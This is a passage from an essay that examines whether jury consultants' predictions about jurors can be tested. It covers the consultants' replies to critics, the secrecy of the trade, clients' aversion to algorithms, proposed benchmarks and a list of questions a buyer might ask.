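Even a small consulting practice could test its predictions at almost no cost if it runs mock trials. It already collects the verdicts, so it would only need to write down a prediction for each participant beforehand.

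### "We don't predict verdicts"

One reply consultants give to critics is that their work isn't meant to predict verdicts. Broda-Bahm (2012), a former president of the American Society of Trial Consultants, wrote *Weird Science* in response to a journalist who had mocked the science of jury selection in Slate. He mostly avoids the phrase "scientific jury selection" because people misunderstand it. He describes the work as social science, "methodical and replicable" but subject to human judgment. Courts allow voir dire to remove biased jurors, and he says consultants estimate each person's risk of bias, mainly from the attitudes that person expresses.

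This is a fair description of the purpose, but that purpose still requires prediction, because a biased juror is one who is more likely than others to go against the client on the same evidence. If the people a consultant marks as high risk vote against the client no more often than everybody else in the same mock trial, the marks are useless to the client. Researchers can still score the consultant, but Broda-Bahm's reply changes how they should do it.

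The consultants' close agreement with one another in the January study gives some support to the claim that the method is replicable.

### "We question people in person"

Diane Wiley, a trial consultant since 1973 who helped found the National Jury Project, replies differently in an exchange with the law professor Adam Benforado. She thinks what matters is getting jurors to talk. She writes that some judges simply ask a roomful of people to raise their hands if they are prejudiced, and that consultants hope for one or two decent open-ended questions. JD Supra's *Don't Read Your Jury*, written by a consultant, also lists better questions first among consultants' contributions.

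On this view, the January study left out most of what consultants do, since they neither wrote the questions nor heard anyone answer. Murthy and colleagues also list this as a limitation. To match the forest, the consultants would have had to use their own questioning to correct 17 of their 42 mistakes, or 40 per cent, without spoiling any correct prediction. That's possible, but experts in other fields did worse relative to formulas when they had interviews to go on.

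It also matters whether the consultant listens to jurors or watches them. *Don't Read Your Jury* warns that anyone who sells an ability to "read" people doesn't have it. But some of the best-known consultants do work this way. Robert Hirschhorn told Lat that he overrides a juror profile when his instincts disagree with it. Pacific Standard's *The Unscientific Science of Jury Selection* quotes Jo-Ellan Dimitrius, who worked for the defence in O.J. Simpson's trial, as saying that intuition plays a major part in her work. The same article cites a review of more than 200 studies in which people spotted 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths, which would make them right 54 per cent of the time if half of all statements were lies.

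A researcher could measure what questioning adds by filming mock jurors as they answer a lawyer's questions. Consultants would judge a random half of the jurors from the questionnaire alone and the other half from the questionnaire and the film. The difference in accuracy would measure the value of seeing and hearing the jurors. Comparing the consultants with a model that used their notes on the film could show whether they combine that information well.

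### "We only need to find the worst few"

The best reply is about strikes. Renato Stabile told Lat that the most important task is removing the "nightmare jurors". Wiley points out that most courts give each side only two or three peremptory strikes in a civil case, so accuracy about a handful of people matters most, and the January study didn't measure that.

In an invented test, 50 of 100 mock jurors find for the plaintiff, who is the client, and 50 find for the defence. A consultant and a model each rate every juror on the five-point scale that *Don't Read Your Jury* describes, from 1 ("great" for the client) to 5 ("terrible"). A rating of 4 or 5 counts as predicting a defence verdict, and each predictor gives 50 such ratings. For simplicity, nobody gets a 3.

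| Rating | Number of jurors | Consultant right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ("terrible") | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 40 | 26 | 28 |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The consultant and the model are each right about 70 per cent of the jurors, and their kappas are identical (0.40). But a lawyer with three strikes will use them on jurors rated 5 ("terrible"). One in ten of the jurors the consultant rates 5 is on the client's side, so the lawyer wastes 0.3 of a strike on average, compared with 0.9 using the model's ratings. The consultant is clearly more useful to this client.

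The example would work just as well with the columns swapped. A random forest can also rank jurors, by the share of its trees that vote for each side, so this reply doesn't favour consultants unless they are especially good at the extremes. The little evidence on that is discouraging. The web-testing professionals' most confident answers were no better than the rest, and the lawyers in the Chicago shadow-jury study, who were scored on the people they actually struck, did at best a little better than chance. Neither group were jury consultants, so the question is still open.

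Murthy and colleagues could get a rough answer from their existing data by checking whether the consultants' unanimous calls were right more often than their two-to-one calls. A proper test needs ratings. To reliably distinguish a predictor whose "terrible" ratings are right 90 per cent of the time from one whose are right 70 per cent of the time, it would need about 60 such ratings from each. If each predictor rates one juror in ten "terrible", that means about 600 jurors.

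### Why nobody has settled it

Jury consulting has existed for half a century, yet such basic questions are still open. One reason is that nobody can rerun a trial with a different jury, so clients judge consultants by their wins, and some consultants will have impressive records by luck alone. If 700 consultants had no effect and each had worked on ten trials with even odds, about 38 of them would have won at least eight, and those 38 would get the recommendations.

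Hirschhorn entered the business after a win of this kind. He told Lat that in 1984, as a lawyer with a case he thought unwinnable, he hired the consultant Cathy Bennett, won, and was hooked. Bennett's work may well have won the case, but Hirschhorn's belief that it was unwinnable was itself a prediction and could have been wrong.

Losses tend to get a different explanation. Donald Trump hired consultants in the E. Jean Carroll and hush-money cases and lost both. Stabile, speaking generally, said that "sometimes you get bad bounces", and pointed to the very difficult jurisdiction in the hush-money trial. In 1997 a jury convicted Louise Woodward, a British nanny accused of killing a baby, although the defence had a highly paid consultant and the prosecution had none. According to FindLaw's *Review of Neil and Dorit Kressel's Stack and Sway*, the judge's limits on questioning had kept the consultants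 from giving useful guidance. These explanations are plausible, but if wins count as evidence of skill and losses only as evidence of a bad venue or a strict judge, no run of results could count against the consultant.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to get better evidence on consultants' accuracy. The American Society of Trial Consultants requires its members to keep even the nature of their work confidential unless the client agrees otherwise. Consultants don't have to tell the court that they are involved, so a researcher can't compile a list of trials that used one. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the law strongly protects a consultant's advice from disclosure to the other side. Clients have good reasons to want this secrecy, since a mock trial exposes the weak points of their case, but it keeps the best evidence in private files.

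Jury consultants also avoid a test that many other experts must pass. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the methods of scientific witnesses. Judges may ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. A consultant who advises a lawyer on which jurors to strike doesn't testify, so no judge examines the method and no opposing lawyer cross-examines the consultant.

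Consultants do give evidence when a lawyer asks to move a trial because local people have already made up their minds. For the surveys they present in support, the society requires a report with the full questionnaire, the sampling method, the training of interviewers, the dates and the completion rate. So the profession can write down its methods in detail when a judge is going to read them. (Written standards have their limits. In the Scott Peterson murder case, students who had worked on such a survey admitted, after the judge had moved the trial, that they had made up some of the answers.)

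Confidence helps keep the business going too. The extra confidence that Diamond noticed among lawyers and their clients may be worth paying for, but a client who feels well prepared has little reason to ask for an error rate. A consultant who admits to misjudging three jurors in ten also has to compete with others who give no figure.

Even critics of consultants can strengthen an untested claim by accepting it. Benforado thinks consultants are already effective and worries that rich clients use them to tilt trials. Wiley, herself a consultant, replied that a "stacked" jury is a myth, and that after hundreds of trials she is usually happy just to have removed most of the people biased against her side.

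### Would clients take advice from a model?

Good evidence about accuracy only helps clients who are willing to act on it. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on a formula or program even when it is more accurate than a person. Psychologists call the opposite tendency algorithm appreciation. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several reasons for aversion from earlier research: people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less easily than a person's, suspect that it ignores individual circumstances, and can't see how it reached its answer.

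Two recent meta-analyses suggest that the average preference is weak and that the task matters a lot. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, someone offered the AI would respond less favourably than someone offered the alternative about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference. Consumers' attitudes are changing quickly, and the paper attributes some of the measured resistance to how researchers study it.

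*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to explain when people prefer AI to humans and when they don't. As MIT Sloan describes it, the researchers combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and had coders rate each task in two ways. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than a human and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach, as in forecasting sales. This probably means that a lawyer's choice between a consultant and a model depends partly on how the lawyer thinks of jury selection. If a consultant describes the job as reading people, it sounds like something no model could do, but if they describe it as weighing answers and scoring each juror from 1 to 5, it sounds a lot like forecasting sales.

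Lawyers may also be harder to persuade than the average person in these studies. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier work in which aversion to algorithms was often stronger among experts in the relevant field. Experts have often thought they saw decisive exceptions to a formula where there were none, so a trial lawyer's distrust of a model is poor evidence that the model is wrong. A client's trust in a model is also poor evidence of its accuracy.

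### Making the claims testable

Regulation is the obvious remedy, but consultants have mostly resisted it. In a 1999 survey of the society's members, 29 per cent favoured state licensing and 55 per cent opposed it. Certification by the society itself was more popular. In a 2005 survey, 47 per cent favoured it and 37 per cent opposed it. The most popular way to check applicants' qualifications in that survey, with 57 per cent support, was to have applicants affirm that they met the criteria. In 2012 Broda-Bahm wrote that the profession was "getting there", but there is still no certification requirement. The harshest penalties Benforado found in the society's code were a public reprimand and expulsion, and an expelled member can go on practising.

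Certification would show that consultants are properly trained, but it wouldn't show that their predictions are accurate. Heise and Heise (2026), in *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science*, propose relying on the client's contract instead. They see fewer threats to research integrity in consultants' private work than in other empirical research, but they still think this work needs scrutiny because its purpose is to influence trials. They are most concerned about mock juries and surveys. Since contracts only help clients who know what to ask for, they also want law schools to train lawyers to be better buyers.

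A contract could require the consultant to hand over the questionnaire, the raw answers, an account of how the mock jurors were recruited, and the results of every mock trial, including the ones that went badly. It could also require a written rating for each real juror before the lawyer uses any strikes. But each client would learn about only one case. A clause allowing the consultant to release the ratings and mock verdicts without names after the case ends would let researchers combine them across cases.

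Published track records would also help the next client. The society's ban on publishing a win-loss record needn't prevent this, because accuracy on mock jurors isn't a win-loss record. But the track record would have to be complete. If a consultant who predicts 69 per cent of jurors correctly ran ten mock trials with 60 people each and published only the best three, their accuracy would appear to be about 75 per cent.

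The society could prevent this kind of selection by running the test itself. Each year it could send every willing member the same 100 questionnaires from mock jurors whose verdicts it already had. It could then publish the members' scores alongside those of the majority-class rule and a simple sum of the answers. At $15 a person, the mock jurors would cost $1,500. Few consultants might volunteer at first, but clients could then ask the others why they hadn't.

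Benchmarking inside a firm would be even easier. Before each mock trial, the consultant would rate every participant from the questionnaire, and an assistant would add up the same answers with equal weights. Afterwards, the firm would score both against the verdicts. With ten mock trials of 60 people each, it could estimate the consultant's accuracy to within about four percentage points, or slightly more because people who hear the same case aren't fully independent. The firm would learn whether its consultants beat simple addition and on what kinds of case. Murthy and colleagues similarly recommend using their models as a benchmark to check consultants' judgments and find their blind spots.

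Benforado would go much further and have a neutral unit inside the court system choose juries, replacing each side's consultants. Wiley objects that no such unit could understand a case as well as the lawyers trying it. Stanley Brodsky and Bronwen Lichtenstein, of the University of Alabama, also found this unrealistic in their reply to Benforado, but they suggested pilot programmes and law-school clinics that would help people choose juries for little or no money. A clinic seems more practical. It could record its ratings in every case as a condition of the free service, and it would have no reputation to protect by hiding the results.

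### What a buyer should ask

Most clients can't wait for the profession to reform. These questions apply equally to a consultant, a polling firm and a company selling an AI model.

1. What exactly do you predict: one juror's private vote, a jury's verdict or the size of an award?
2. How many predictions have you written down before the outcome was known, and how many were wrong? Hirschhorn told Lat that his focus groups are right about liability in civil cases more than 80 per cent of the time. That would be useful to know, but if it meant 20 verdicts out of 25, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent. The client should also ask what happened to the cases that settled.
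3. What would I have scored by always guessing the more common outcome, or by adding up the answers?
4. What kinds of case did you test this on? A model vendor should say how many different lawsuits the test covered and whether any of the test cases were also in the training data.
5. How wide is the margin of error? Chao, Robertson and Yokum give the example of a small mock jury that puts the chance of winning at 66 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from 44.7 to 83.6 per cent, so the client still can't tell whether to expect a win or a loss. With 1,000 mock jurors, the margin shrinks to about three points either way.
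6. Are you more accurate about the people you rate as worst for me? Ask for the figures on those people alone.
7. Would a colleague working from your notes give the same ratings? The equivalent question for a vendor is whether the same juror will get the same score next month, after the company has updated its model.
8. Which answers produced this rating, and do people of one race or sex give those answers more often than others? The lawyer may have to explain the strike to a judge.
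9. In what kind of case would you advise me not to use your method? Someone who has tested a method properly will usually have found a few.
10. Will you rate our mock jurors in writing before they vote, and let us score the ratings?
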